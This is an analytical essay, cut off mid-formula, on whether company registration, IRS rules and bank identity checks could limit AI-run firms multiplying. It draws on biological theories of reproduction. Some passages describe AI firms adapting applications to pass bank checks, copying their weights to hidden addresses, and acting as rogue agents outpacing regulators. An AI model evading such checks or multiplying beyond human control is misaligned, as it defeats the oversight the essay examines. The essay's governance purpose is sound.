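# Company registration and bank checks as limits on the multiplication of AI-run firms

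## What a new company needs from registries, banks and people

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, regardless of who legally owns it. Such a firm may write software, answer customers and pay suppliers with little human help, but it cannot create another company on its own. A company comes into existence when a public registry accepts a filing, and it can use ordinary money only if a bank or payment provider agrees to hold and move it. A new firm therefore needs the consent or services of registries, tax offices, banks and payment providers. Very often it also needs a formation agent, a business that files the papers for new companies on behalf of clients.

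AI-run firms might begin to found other firms. A successor firm is a new firm that operates much like the AI-run firm that did most of the work of founding it. If each AI-run firm founded several successors, and those did the same, the number of such firms could grow quickly. If every new company needs an identified human, the number of people willing to take that role might limit this growth. How well that limit could work depends first on what registries and banks require.

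Discussions of AI and companies often conflate legally different situations. In some cases AI only does the paperwork, as when a person decides to open a bakery, has an AI assistant fill in the forms, and then owns and runs the business. In others, AI manages the firm. A 2026 Financial Times article, carried by The Irish Times, described two Helsinki-based founders whose AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) was managing the construction of a biotech laboratory on a budget of roughly $500,000, from buying the instruments to instructing the contractors. The same article described a London start-up whose only staff are two men, each with five screens on which agents work day and night. One of them complained that checking the agents' output was exhausting. Management by AI evidently comes in degrees, and both of these businesses have human founders.

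Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, calls firms with no human owner "humanless companies" in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). He treats them as a hypothetical that may soon become real, but allows that some may already exist with nobody checking. An AI system can file the papers for a firm that people will run, or run a firm whose papers a lawyer filed, without removing the human owner. Even the AI-managed company form that Delaware was still considering in November 2026 would keep a single member, according to Fortune (2026) and Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

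The beneficial owner of a company is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, as the law defines those terms. If a woman in Leeds owns one company and that company owns another, she is the beneficial owner of both. The registrant is the human whose name and identity documents are used for a new company's filings or accounts. A nominee is a person who appears on the record as director or owner on behalf of someone else. In an ordinary small business the registrant and the beneficial owner are the same person, but under a nominee arrangement they are different people. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and similar firms to identify their customers, including the people behind corporate customers, and to monitor their accounts afterwards.

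### Founding a limited liability company in Ohio

The usual legal form for a small American business is the limited liability company (LLC). Its owners, called members, are not normally personally liable for its debts. Each state has its own LLC law. Ohio's is a useful example because the company behind the best-known AI-led formation of 2026 says the formation took place there.

Founding a company starts with a document called the articles of organization. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), the articles must give the company's name, the name and street address of an agent who will accept legal papers for it, and the agent's signed acceptance of the role. The statute requires little else, and the articles need not name an owner or a manager. The company exists once the secretary of state, who keeps the registry, files the articles.

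The founder does not have to be human. Under the Ohio Revised Code (2021), "one or more persons" execute the articles, and a person can be an individual, an entity, a trust, an estate, a government or a nominee. An existing company can therefore found a new one. AI systems are not on that list, so software that prepares the articles has to act in the name of someone or something that is. The registry also seeks little identity data. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Start a Limited Liability Company in Ohio* tells filers to remove personal information and warns that the office may reject any document containing a Social Security number.

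Filing to form an LLC in Ohio costs $99, and the state requires no annual report, according to Venture Smarter's *How Much Does an LLC Cost in Ohio?*, a commercial guide. Standard processing takes three to seven business days, according to Bizee, a formation agent, and founders can pay for faster service. Without the filing there is no legal entity, so the people behind the business can still trade, but they are personally responsible for its contracts and debts.

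Before filing, a new company needs an agent to accept lawsuits and other legal papers, because the articles must include the agent's acceptance of the role. Most states call this a registered agent, and Ohio calls it a statutory agent. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.09 Legal agents of limited liability companies* allows the agent to be a natural person who lives in the state or an entity with a business address there. A founder who lives in Ohio can do the job for free, while commercial agents charge $80 to $300 a year, according to Venture Smarter. Because the agent, too, can be a company, an LLC can reach this point without any natural person on the public record as its owner or manager.

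The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, gives each business a nine-digit employer identification number (EIN). The application must name a "responsible party", which the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines as someone who owns, controls or exercises effective control over the entity and who directly or indirectly manages its funds and assets. The responsible party must be a human, except that government bodies may name an entity.

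The IRS used to accept an entity as the responsible party, until revised instructions required a natural person, according to The National Law Review. Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* says the purpose is to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities", companies with no live person whom the IRS can contact. A company run by software with no accountable human behind it would fit that description well, although the IRS was not thinking of AI.

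A nominee may register a company with the state but may not apply for its employer identification number. The IRS defines a nominee as someone with limited authority to act for an entity during its formation and little or no control over its assets. A founder who uses one must identify the real responsible party before applying for the number. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual with authority to bind the entity must sign the application.

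The IRS's *Get an employer identification number* describes a free online tool that issues an employer identification number (EIN) within minutes if the applicant supplies the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. Anyone applying on the company's behalf needs signed authorisation. Getting an EIN takes about four business days by fax and about four weeks by mail, according to the IRS's *Employer identification number*, and firms whose main place of business is abroad must apply by phone, fax or mail.

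The IRS also issues only one EIN per responsible party per day. This in effect limits each responsible party to 365 new companies a year, though the IRS does not present the rule as a control on growth in the number of companies.

According to Nossaman, a new entity cannot open bank accounts or start payroll without an EIN. The IRS is more cautious, stating in *How to get an employer identification number for your business* (2026) that many banks require one.

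The company must then satisfy a bank, which asks for more information. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, from a company that sells business accounts, lists six items an LLC must provide, beginning with the IRS letter that confirms its EIN. The bank must also identify the people behind the company. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), from a seller of cryptocurrency infrastructure, summarises the federal requirement as name, date of birth, address and government-issued identification for the beneficial owners of a business account.

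A bank also has more discretion than a registry. The secretary of state checks that the articles are complete, while a bank can refuse a customer it doesn't want. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), published on Meow's own site, lists what can push an application into a longer review: owners spread across several countries, a banking history that has raised flags, or a pattern of business that doesn't look like a standard software or services firm. An AI-run firm with unusual ownership might well meet more than one of these criteria. A company that no bank accepts still legally exists and can sign contracts and own property, but it can't keep dollars in the banking system or receive a wire or ordinary bank transfer in its own name.

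The last service is payment processing, which lets a business take cards. Payment providers have similar identification duties and usually charge a share of each sale. Some also help form companies. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* gives $500 as the starting price of Stripe Atlas, a service from the payment company Stripe. Atlas sets up a Delaware corporation, supplies a registered agent for the first year and files for the EIN, which then typically takes one to two weeks. A firm without card processing can send invoices and wait for bank transfers. That may be only a nuisance for a business that sells to other businesses, but it could be fatal for one that sells cheap subscriptions to the public.

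With a commercial agent at the prices above, the compulsory fees for the first year total between $179 and $399, so money is hardly an obstacle. But from the EIN onward, the sequence requires a person with documents.

### How Britain differs

In the United Kingdom, founders must identify a company's initial owners earlier in the process. Knobel points out that form IN01, which they use to incorporate, requires the name and address of each subscriber (initial shareholder), whereas Ohio's articles do not. A subscriber may itself be a company, though. Knobel observes more broadly that most countries, perhaps all, require a person only implicitly, and that this can be either a human or a legal person.

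European Union law requires member states to allow remote registration for at least private limited companies, and Knobel cites Estonia, where it takes less than two hours. He considers this the weak point because software that can produce a false name and a picture of a passport never has to meet an official. He proposes suspending remote registration until officials can tell real video from fabricated video, and requiring at least one human, preferably resident and legally liable, to appear in person. This would reverse much of the work governments have done over the years to make registration convenient.

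Federal reporting rules do not make up for the limited information in Ohio's articles. Congress required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, but companies formed in the United States have been exempt since 2025, according to the formation agent File.Business. An Ohio LLC therefore discloses a human to the IRS and its bank, but not in any public register.

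### The agent-led formations of 2026

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a small project by the developer Justice Conder, announced that its AI agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio and obtained an EIN and a bank account for it. Two days later BlockEden.xyz repeated the story as fact. According to its article, Manfred completed the EIN application through the IRS's online portal and received the number within seconds, opened a federally insured account in the company's name, set up a wallet for more than 30 kinds of digital asset, and planned to begin trading cryptocurrency by the end of the month. The article also claims that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers.

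Other accounts were more careful. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* wrote of a "claimed" formation and quoted Conder as saying only that "to the company's knowledge" no agent had done this before. BlockEden.xyz bases its account on ClawBank's disclosure and two news sites, and lists no Ohio filing among its sources. An Ohio filing would show that the company exists, when it was formed, and who agreed to accept its legal papers, but not whether a person or a program filled in the form.

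The rules for founding a company are a better guide to which human stood behind this one. Ohio's registry did not require an owner's name, so the state filing may well name only a statutory agent, which could itself be a company. The IRS did require a natural person with a taxpayer number. As BlockEden.xyz notes later in the same article, either ClawBank named Conder or another human as responsible party, in which case Manfred is not the controller of record, or the form contained statements the IRS would consider inaccurate. The bank faced the same problem, because Manfred has no passport or driving licence. ClawBank answered publicly that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required", without naming the person.

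Manfred most likely did the paperwork, and perhaps went on to run the business, with a human's identity attached at the two points where American rules require one. That would still be notable automation, but the company would have a person behind it. According to ClawBank, the company had just obtained permission from a state registry, the IRS and a bank, although Manfred's account on X declared, "I do not need permission to exist."

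Commercial versions arrived at almost the same time, one of them a day earlier. doola's *Start a U.S. Company in Minutes Without Leaving Claude or Replit* (2026), a press release of 30 April, announces a service that forms Wyoming LLCs through a conversation with an AI assistant. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems call outside services. The assistant collects the details and passes them to doola's existing formation system, and the human founder then receives a link and pays. doola stresses that founders need no US Social Security number and says that it has served more than 15,000 of them in over 175 countries. The release describes no identity check within the conversation itself. doola sells an EIN and a bank account as further services, and the identity requirements would apply at those steps.

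Meow followed on 28 May with a more complete package. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) promised customers a legal entity, a bank account, a corporate card and a first invoice from one conversation, and invited them to give every agent its own LLC. He added that, by default, agents cannot move money by themselves, and that the customer decides whether to allow wires and other transfers, and up to what amount.

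Ten days later Crawford published a walkthrough, the most detailed inside account of the sequence. He gave the assistant Claude a single prompt, and it returned four questions: what type of entity, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. To answer the last, he had to verify his identity on his phone through Plaid, a financial-data company, with his Social Security number, driving licence and a selfie. Plaid returned a token to the agent, so the documents never reached the model. Claude then filed with Delaware, applied for the EIN, and queued the bank application until the number came through. Grasshopper Bank, which holds the deposits, ran its compliance review and the account opened. Claude issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent an invoice to a friend of Crawford's who had agreed to receive it.

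Crawford calls the identity check "the only human-touch step", but his own narrative includes others. He supplied the answers about the source of the company's funds, and the customer, amount and description for the invoice. The account's powers to send money also stay off until a human turns them on. He doesn't mention the signed authorisation that the IRS asks of third parties who apply for someone else. This vendor's demonstration with a friendly customer is good evidence that the steps can be completed in sequence without much typing, but weaker evidence about what happens to an applicant the bank finds odd.

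It does identify the human, a named individual who proved his identity as beneficial owner, which the company's bank account depended on. In a second post, *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, Crawford (2026) recommends that anyone running two or more agents in production form an LLC for each, with a parent company owning all of them. This comes close to advising operators to multiply AI-run firms, but the operator still answers the four questions and repeats the identity check for each new one. Crawford says that each company takes about fifteen minutes, and the next one fifteen more. But under the IRS's daily limit, an operator who serves as responsible party for every company can't get the second company's EIN, or open its bank account, until the next day.

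Labasky's *Clawprint-skill*, a smaller rival, is an add-on for AI agents that offers Wyoming companies in which a human "sponsor" is the legal owner and the operating agreement gives authority to the agent. The advertised price is about $150, plus $10 a month, and the process takes three to ten days. The sponsor, who must be a US citizen or resident, passes a "one-time" KYC check and can then view all the businesses he or she sponsors. This appears to mean that one check could serve for many firms, so the human's part might shrink. The site that hosts the add-on has flagged it as suspicious after a security scan, so its promises are weak evidence that the service works, though they do show what someone thought would sell.

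### How many companies people found

Any AI-run firms would add to an already very large number of business applications and registrations. Weekly applications to form new businesses in the United States never averaged 80,000 in the fifteen years to 2019, but have almost always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, according to an analysis by the asset manager Apollo, cited by The Irish Times. That rate amounts to more than five million applications a year. In Britain, founders registered 28,100 application-software companies in the first half of 2026, up 40 per cent, according to official registry data counted by the research firm Beauhurst and the bank NatWest. This one sector therefore averaged a little over a thousand registrations a week.

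The article presents both figures as signs that AI is contributing to a rise in start-ups. The British figure is suggestive, since coding agents have helped founders most in software. The American comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out the years between 2019 and late 2022, so it cannot show whether the rise began with ChatGPT or before it. It also counts applications to form businesses, not businesses that are already trading.

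Neither series counts AI-run firms separately. A registry like Ohio's could not count them either, because its articles have no question about who or what will manage the company. BlockEden.xyz predicted in May that the number of companies formed by AI agents might grow from one to a thousand within the year. If it had, those companies would have made up about one in five thousand of the year's American applications.

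## Whether founding a firm is reproduction that relies on outside machinery

A count of every company that AI agents had formed would not show whether AI-run firms were multiplying, because it would include both companies that people founded with an assistant's help and companies that other firms founded. Biologists similarly distinguish between making something and reproducing, but they have found the distinction hard to apply even to strawberries.

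The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction suits firms unusually well because he made it permissive on purpose. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from an informal idea of reproduction with three criteria: there must be a new individual, one or more specific earlier individuals must be primarily responsible for producing it, and parent and offspring must be of the same kind, broadly understood. The criteria separate reproduction from growth, as when a tree puts out a branch, from the appearance of something with no definite parent, and from the making of artefacts, as when a spider spins a web. He adds that they could apply to groups of organisms or to things outside biology.

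### Growth, copies and outside machinery

Growth can be hard to tell apart from reproduction. What look like hundreds of separate quaking aspens, spread over many acres, may all have grown from one shared root system. A strawberry plant sends out runners that take root and become new plants, and the connecting runners then break easily. Some botanists treat all such shoots as parts of one individual because they have the same genes. The biologist Daniel Janzen went further and described all the dandelions cloned from one original plant as a single very large tree with no trunk.

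Godfrey-Smith rejects the genetic test because it would mean that a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced, yet bacteria clearly evolve. He requires only that an observer can tell which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and the next begins, so identical copies can count as separate individuals. An AI-run firm might copy its prompts (the written instructions that steer an AI system) unchanged into a new firm. On this view, the exact copying is no reason to deny that the new firm is a separate one.

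In *Individuals*, a chapter of a later book, Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducers by where their reproductive machinery is located. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, relies on outside conditions but carries its own machinery for making another bacterium. A collective reproducer, such as an animal made of cells, has parts that can also reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer depends entirely on machinery outside itself. For example, a virus has to enter a cell and get it to copy the viral genes and make new protein coats, and a gene multiplies only when a cell copies it.

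The boundaries between Godfrey-Smith's categories are loose. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that handle respiration, descend from free-living bacteria and now lie somewhere between simple and scaffolded reproducers. The online essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* quotes a passage from the 2009 book in which he calls his categories idealised and says many actual cases fall outside or between them.

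*Towards a Dynamic Interaction Network of Life* argues that no component of the biological world can reproduce, or even persist, alone. That seems right, and one could object that everything alive is therefore scaffolded. But the term would be useless if it covered every kind of dependence, and a bacterium in a broth still differs from a virus because it has its own copying machinery inside it. For control over firms, it matters more whether somebody can withhold the outside thing. A bank account, unlike the sunlight an oak needs, requires an application that a compliance officer can turn down.

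### Reproduction without shared matter

A parent can reproduce without giving its offspring any of its own matter, as a retrovirus such as HIV does. Its genes consist of RNA, and when it infects a cell, it causes the cell to copy the viral sequence into the cell's own DNA. The cell later transcribes that sequence back into RNA and makes the proteins for new viral coats. The parent thus determines the form of the new particle, including small variations, while the cell supplies all the matter, except when some of the parent's matter happens to be recycled. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction.

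He grants that some processes that rely on outside machinery are not clearly reproduction. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type misfold in the same way. He finds it a very dubious case of reproduction because it passes on only one feature, to a protein that already existed. The business equivalent would be an AI-run firm that persuades an existing, human-run company to adopt its prompts and let an AI make its decisions. This would add an AI-run firm without a new company or a registry filing.

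James Griesemer, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, sets a stricter standard. Godfrey-Smith quotes his definition of reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". This means that offspring start out as pieces of their parents and must develop before they can reproduce.

Babcock (2019), in *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, uses Griesemer's example of the photocopier to explain the appeal of this standard. A photocopier makes sheets just like the original, yet nobody thinks that the original has reproduced, and it is hard to explain why by looking only at form. Babcock also doubts that a threshold for the amount of copied information would help. If scientists copied part of a genome and happened to guess the rest, it would be unclear whether they had copied enough, whether the copied part was 99 per cent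 or one per cent.

Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses evolve, often in ways that harm us, so any concept of reproduction used in evolutionary theory must include them. The logic of Darwinism does not require parents to contribute matter to their offspring. He concedes that formal reproduction is unusual and that it depends on other things that reproduce in the ordinary way.

Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, took up the challenge using HIV itself. He argued that the virus has material relations with its offspring that are too complex for a simple division between form and matter. Babcock sets out a later version of the argument, based on ownership. A virus that has a cell's components assembled into its own structure makes them its own, as an animal does with food it digests, and so does pass on matter. By then Griesemer was also describing material overlap as a heuristic,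 a reason to look for material connections, which is much weaker than a necessary condition.

Godfrey-Smith has the stronger argument about evolution. If taking ownership is enough to make the cell's molecules the virus's own, then requiring material overlap rules out very little. Babcock himself uses this idea of ownership to include genomes that researchers assemble from purchased chemicals.

Griesemer's requirements for reproduction are still worth applying to firms, because firms meet them better than viruses do. A successor firm receives copies of its parent's prompts and tools, which pass on form but not material. It may also receive money transferred from the parent's account, which is material overlap in a fairly plain sense, though there is no such overlap if an outside investor provides the money. Firms also develop, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a stretch to say that viruses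 do. When a registry accepts its articles, a company may have little more than a name and an agent for legal papers, and it will usually need a bank account and some income before it can pay to found another firm.

### Which foundings have a parent firm

Suppose a translator in Ohio founds a translation agency and leaves its day-to-day decisions to AI agents. The agency is a new individual and she is primarily responsible for it, but because she is a person and it is a firm, she has made an artefact in Godfrey-Smith's terms. The agency has a founder but no parent firm, even if an AI assistant chose its name and filed the papers. The same is true of the company that Crawford set up through Claude in his walkthrough. Going by the published accounts, it is also true of Aineko LLC, since the agent that reportedly formed it belonged to a human developer's project.

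Firms can closely resemble each other without one descending from another. If a thousand customers of one formation service all found translation agencies on the same AI model, the agencies may be nearly indistinguishable because they share a supplier. If someone had changed one agency's prompts last month, and the firms it founded this month carried the change while other firms did not, that would be good evidence of descent.

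Suppose the Ohio agency sets up a subsidiary for legal contracts. It owns the subsidiary outright, writes its prompts, can empty its bank account every evening and can close it at will. Legally, these are two companies, but in the biological comparison this is close to an aspen growing another trunk from the same roots, so the agency has grown rather than reproduced. Similarly, an operator who follows Crawford's advice to give every AI agent its own LLC under one parent company still has a single business, despite the many registry entries.

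Control comes in degrees, though, so whether a subsidiary counts as a separate individual is also a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith says that if new strawberry plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their differences, then they meet the requirements for Darwinian change, however we classify growth by runners. A subsidiary that may rewrite its own prompts, keep its earnings and found further subsidiaries is close to being a separate individual, even if its parent is still a registered shareholder.

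Reproduction is clearest when the new firm is independent. Suppose the Ohio agency adapts its prompts for a new firm that will translate patents, buys it software tools, transfers $5,000 to it and gives up any power to alter or close it. The patent firm then chooses its own customers and keeps what it earns. It is a new individual of the same broad kind as the agency, which is primarily responsible for creating it. None of the agent-led formations of 2026 fits this description.

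The human registrant makes the word "primarily" harder to apply. If a man lends his name and passport to the patent firm and takes no further interest in it, the agency founded it. If the firm was his idea and the agency only carried it out, he is the founder and there is no parent firm. Godfrey-Smith offers no rule for the cases in between. He asks what sort of causal influence reproduction requires, and how much, and calls the result a "gray area". Legal ownership doesn't settle the matter, because parentage depends on who did what. Ownership is still relevant, because if one person owns both firms and rewrites their prompts as he likes, the two are a single business.

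An AI-run firm's need for a human registrant resembles a fungus's need for algae in a lichen, which is a partnership between the two. The fungus can release spores by itself, but a spore forms a new lichen only if it meets the right algae. Similarly, an AI-run firm might prepare any number of successors, but each would still have to find a person to register it.

*Individuals* also uses a bottleneck to distinguish a new individual from the continued growth of an old one. Animals pass through a one-cell stage, so a small mutation then can affect everything that develops from that cell. Godfrey-Smith uses this test for collective reproducers and doubts that it helps elsewhere, but it applies fairly well to firms. A patent firm that starts from two pages of instructions and $5,000 passes through a bottleneck, and an error in those pages will shape whatever it becomes. A division that the agency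 spins off with its agents, customers and archive intact hardly passes through one.

Founding a company does not always increase the population of firms. If the agency closes in Ohio and moves its prompts and money to a new company in Wyoming, the new firm only replaces the old one. This resembles metamorphosis, which *Individuals* distinguishes from reproduction because a caterpillar can become only one butterfly.

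In other cases, the original kind of firm reappears only after a generation of a different kind. Ferns have a similar cycle. Their spores grow into small heart-shaped plants that look nothing like ferns, and these plants produce the next ferns. Godfrey-Smith's *Complex Life Cycles and the Evolutionary Process* (2022) compares such cycles and treats reproduction as production combined with recurrence, so the original form must return, but not necessarily in the next generation. The translation agency could likewise found a formation business that then founds translation agencies. A bank that compared each applicant only with its immediate founder would miss this recurrence.

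A registry receives only a set of articles and a fee each from the subsidiary, the patent firm and the relocated agency. A rise in company registrations could therefore reflect growth, relocation or reproduction, and it is impossible to tell which from the filings alone.

### How far the comparison with viruses holds

Like a virus, an AI-run firm trying to found an independent successor depends on others, namely a registry and a bank or payment provider. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

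Viral reproduction and the founding of a firm differ most in who does the building. An infected cell uses its own materials to copy the viral genes and make the coat. A registry creates the legal person but contributes nothing to how the business works. Ohio's articles, for example, have no place for prompts, tools or a budget. The founding firm assembles these elsewhere, on computers it rents and with AI models it pays to use, and the registry and the bank then accept the new firm.

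The company that supplies the model or the computers plays the part of the cell in this process, if anything does. Its machines carry out the successor's work on instructions from outside, much as a cell works from viral genes. Anyone who took the virus as a serious guide to control would start with model and cloud providers before banks.

Griesemer's sense of "scaffolding" fits the gatekeepers better. He defines developmental scaffolding as any interaction that gives a developing thing capacities it would otherwise have lacked, or acquired more slowly or with more difficulty. A business bank account is a reasonable example, since it lets the firm receive wire transfers although the bank copies nothing in the firm. On this reading, gatekeepers help a firm develop, and the founding firm does most of the reproducing.

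An AI-run operation also differs from a virus in what it can do without outside help. According to *Individuals*, viruses can do nothing without the metabolism of cells. An AI-run operation can still answer customers and write software without a company, though whoever backs it is then personally at risk.

Cells resist infection through chemistry, whereas the people who run registries and banks follow rules that they can explain and change. A bank officer can ask where an applicant's money came from, work out what sort of business it is and refuse it on that ground. A legislature can order every registry in the state to refuse that sort of business from a given date. Cells can do nothing similar, which is the best reason to expect more from gatekeepers than the virus comparison would suggest.

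Unfortunately, the applicants can also learn about the checks and adapt to them. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* contrasts a virus, which drifts until it meets a cell it can infect, with a person who goes and finds a hammer. The essay discusses agency in general, not firms, but an AI-run firm is much more like the person in this respect. It can read the filing rules of fifty states and compare their fees. A virus that no longer fits its host has to wait for a chance mutation, but when a bank turns the firm down and gives a reason, the firm can correct its application and try another bank the same afternoon.

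Gatekeepers also differ from a virus's host cell in that they often earn a fee from each firm they admit, while the cell gets nothing from the virus. A formation agent that turns away a doubtful client simply loses the fee. Banks have more mixed incentives, since they want deposits and card revenue but also bear some of the harm when a customer turns out to be a fraud. Refusals therefore probably come mostly from gatekeepers that could be harmed by admitting a bad client.

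Cultivated fruit may be a better comparison than viruses. Godfrey-Smith mentions that every Red Delicious apple tree derives from one tree in Iowa, and that growers have propagated the champagne grape Pinot meunier by cuttings for hundreds of years. These plants depend on people who know what they are propagating, profit from it and could stop. The comparison is also imperfect, because growers choose a vine for its grapes, while a registry clerk checks only that the form is complete.

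An independent successor firm therefore falls somewhere between a simple and a scaffolded reproducer, as mitochondria do. It is scaffolded to the extent that outside bodies supply its legal identity and its access to money. The parent firm does the rest of the work itself, though on rented machinery.

### Evolution and the point of control

A population can evolve even if it depends on outside machinery to reproduce. *Individuals* applies the same three criteria to genes, groups, artefacts and ideas: they must vary, pass on traits when they reproduce, and differ in how much they reproduce. Viruses meet all three criteria, although they depend on cells for all their copying.

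Independent successor firms could also meet the conditions for natural selection. Their prompts and tools would differ, their files would copy almost perfectly, and firms that earned more could afford to found more. Heredity is the doubtful condition, since firms may behave alike because they run on the same commercial model, which comes from the supplier. One update to that model would change parents and offspring together. A parent can transmit only what it adds to the model, such as its prompts, tools, customer list and policy on founding other firms. That policy matters most, because a firm whose instructions favour founding will leave more copies of those instructions.

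Scholars disagree about whether even ordinary organisations evolve in Darwin's sense. Reydon and Scholz deny that organisational ecology, the study of how populations of organisations change, is a Darwinian programme. In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, Dollimore (2013) argues that it can be one, and objects that they insist on direct biological analogies when they should apply core Darwinian principles. If she is right, the failures of the virus comparison aren't evidence that AI-run firms can't evolve. To evolve, the firms would only need to vary, inherit traits and differ in success.

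Gatekeepers would then influence which firms multiply as well as how many. Banks spend longer checking applicants that seem unusual, so the lineages that spread fastest would be those whose successors look ordinary on paper. Some would look ordinary because they were harmless, and others because they had inherited application answers that tend to pass the checks.

This kind of evolution doesn't require firms to do the founding. Researchers in the Sc2.0 project have been building synthetic yeast chromosomes, and Babcock argues that such genomes would belong to the yeast's lineage even though people and machines outside it did the copying. Similarly, people might copy a profitable AI-run firm's prompts because the firm sells them or because somebody leaked them. Firms that used the copies would not be successor firms, since the original firm did little to found them. Its traits would still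 spread, and a rule that applied only to firms founding firms would not prevent this.

Dependence on outside machinery does, however, give whoever runs it some control over reproduction. Animal bodies show how much such control can achieve. The cells of a body vary and divide, and some outcompete their neighbours, but only the cells that produce eggs and sperm can give rise to a new animal. A skin cell's success therefore has little long-term effect. Godfrey-Smith's *Individuals* describes the cells as partly "de-Darwinized". A government could attempt something similar with AI-run firms by letting them grow as large as they like but allowing only identified people to found independent firms.

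Registrars and banks could keep AI-run firms from multiplying without blocking every new one. They would only need to lower the firms' reproduction number, the average number of successors per firm that survive to found others. If each firm left at most one successor, the population could not grow, and one lineage could outdo another only while the total shrank.

Such control may not last. *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* (Bourrat 2022) studies groups that at first exist only because of their surroundings, like deer that form herds only because the grass grows in patches. "Scaffold" here means a structure in the environment, not copying machinery. In an earlier model by Bourrat and colleagues, a patchy environment led simulated particles to form groups with traits of their own, such as slower growth, but the traits would vanish if the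 conditions changed. In the newer simulation, Bourrat linked the particles' growth rate to their ability to disperse. After he removed the patches, the groups kept their traits indefinitely, and small mutations did not undo them.

Company law might affect AI-run firms as the patches affected the particles. It requires each company to have its own name and, in practice, its own bank account. Firms that began keeping separate budgets and prompts for that reason could continue to do so if a registry struck them off. The particle simulation is weak evidence about firms, and shows only that dependence on an outside structure can fade under some conditions. For AI-run firms, this would depend on whether they could still be paid and make enforceable contracts without registration.

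## The case that registration and bank checks could limit AI-run firms

As long as AI-run firms need registration and bank accounts, governments could use company registries and banks to limit how fast the firms multiply. Governments know which institutions these are and can tell them what to do, and banks already turn some applicants away. Governments also would not have to find every AI-run firm or understand the model that runs it.

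The checks could miss many applicants and still keep AI-run firms from growing in number. They would only have to bring the firms' reproduction number, the average number of new firms each firm sets up, below one. Epidemics end in the same way, even though many infections are still passed on.

### Proposals that point in this direction

Nobody seems to have made this argument in full for firms that found other firms. Its parts come from proposals with a different aim, usually finding someone to hold responsible when an AI agent causes harm.

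Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) come closest to making this case in *How to Count AIs*. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. A public registry would list its owners and the digital keys its agents sign with. Any AI agent taking economically significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp, and businesses would have to check the registration before dealing with the agent, much as banks check customers now. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system.

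They want compulsion because some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Money launderers prefer secrecy, and ordinary firms may hope to escape blame by not asking. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach relies more on incentives and would offer legal protections such as limited liability to agents that register.

Arbel and colleagues also consider an AI agent that copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a hidden web address. They compare these weights to DNA in a test tube, because nothing happens until someone runs them, which takes computing power and so costs money. Without an A-corp of its own, the copy would be "effectively unbanked". Sellers of computing power would also prefer a registered customer, because they can enforce a contract against one. If the copy stays inside the original A-corp, it has to share that firm's existing assets. On this account,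 equipping a copy is expensive even though making one is cheap, and a limit on successor firms needs that kind of scarcity.

However, Arbel and colleagues expect "a great many" A-corps and think this would make the world safer, because firms that profit from trade would have reason to act together against a rogue one. Using their registry to limit the number of A-corps would therefore serve a purpose they don't share.

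Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a similar registry of AI agents, modelled on company registration. If the law required everyone who deals with an agent to verify its registration, revoking that registration would cut the agent off from its bank, suppliers and customers at once. She calls this an "off-switch". Private parties would enforce the state's decision, as employers do when they check that a new employee has the right to work.

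Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report ideas from a workshop held that August with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry. They describe the option of limiting AI agents' access to payment systems and setting up procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also want an identification system that tracks the genealogy of agents as they split, copy themselves or merge. They worry that rogue agents might accumulate money faster than regulators could react, but a bank would also need a record of descent to tell a successor firm from an ordinary start-up. Their identification scheme is looser than the one Hadfield proposes alone, because it could begin with voluntary adoption by industry and a business could choose to ignore an agent's identity entirely.

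Banks' existing customer checks identify the human but record nothing about the agent, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The checks can still obstruct an agent. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) criticizes payment systems for requiring government identification, a physical address and a phone number, and for treating rapid sequences of transactions as suspicious. It regards these as barriers to useful agents, but they also suggest that many of the controls needed to limit AI-run firms already exist.

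### How many refusals are enough

The reproduction number, R, depends on how many successors a firm attempts (a), the chance that an attempt gets past the gatekeepers (q), and the chance that an admitted firm survives long enough to found others (s):

R = a × q × s

The values in this example are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI-run firms. Suppose each firm attempts five successors and three in ten of those admitted survive to found others. If the gatekeepers admitted every attempt, R would be 5 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the number of firms would grow by half with each generation. To bring R below 1, the gatekeepers would have to keep q below 1/(a × s), or two-thirds in this example. The number of firms would therefore shrink even if they admitted three in five attempts.

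The value of q depends on how many providers an applicant can try. Say that each bank admits a successor firm with chance p, and that the firm can apply to k banks whose decisions are independent of one another. Each bank refuses with chance 1 − p, so all of them refuse with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one says yes is therefore:

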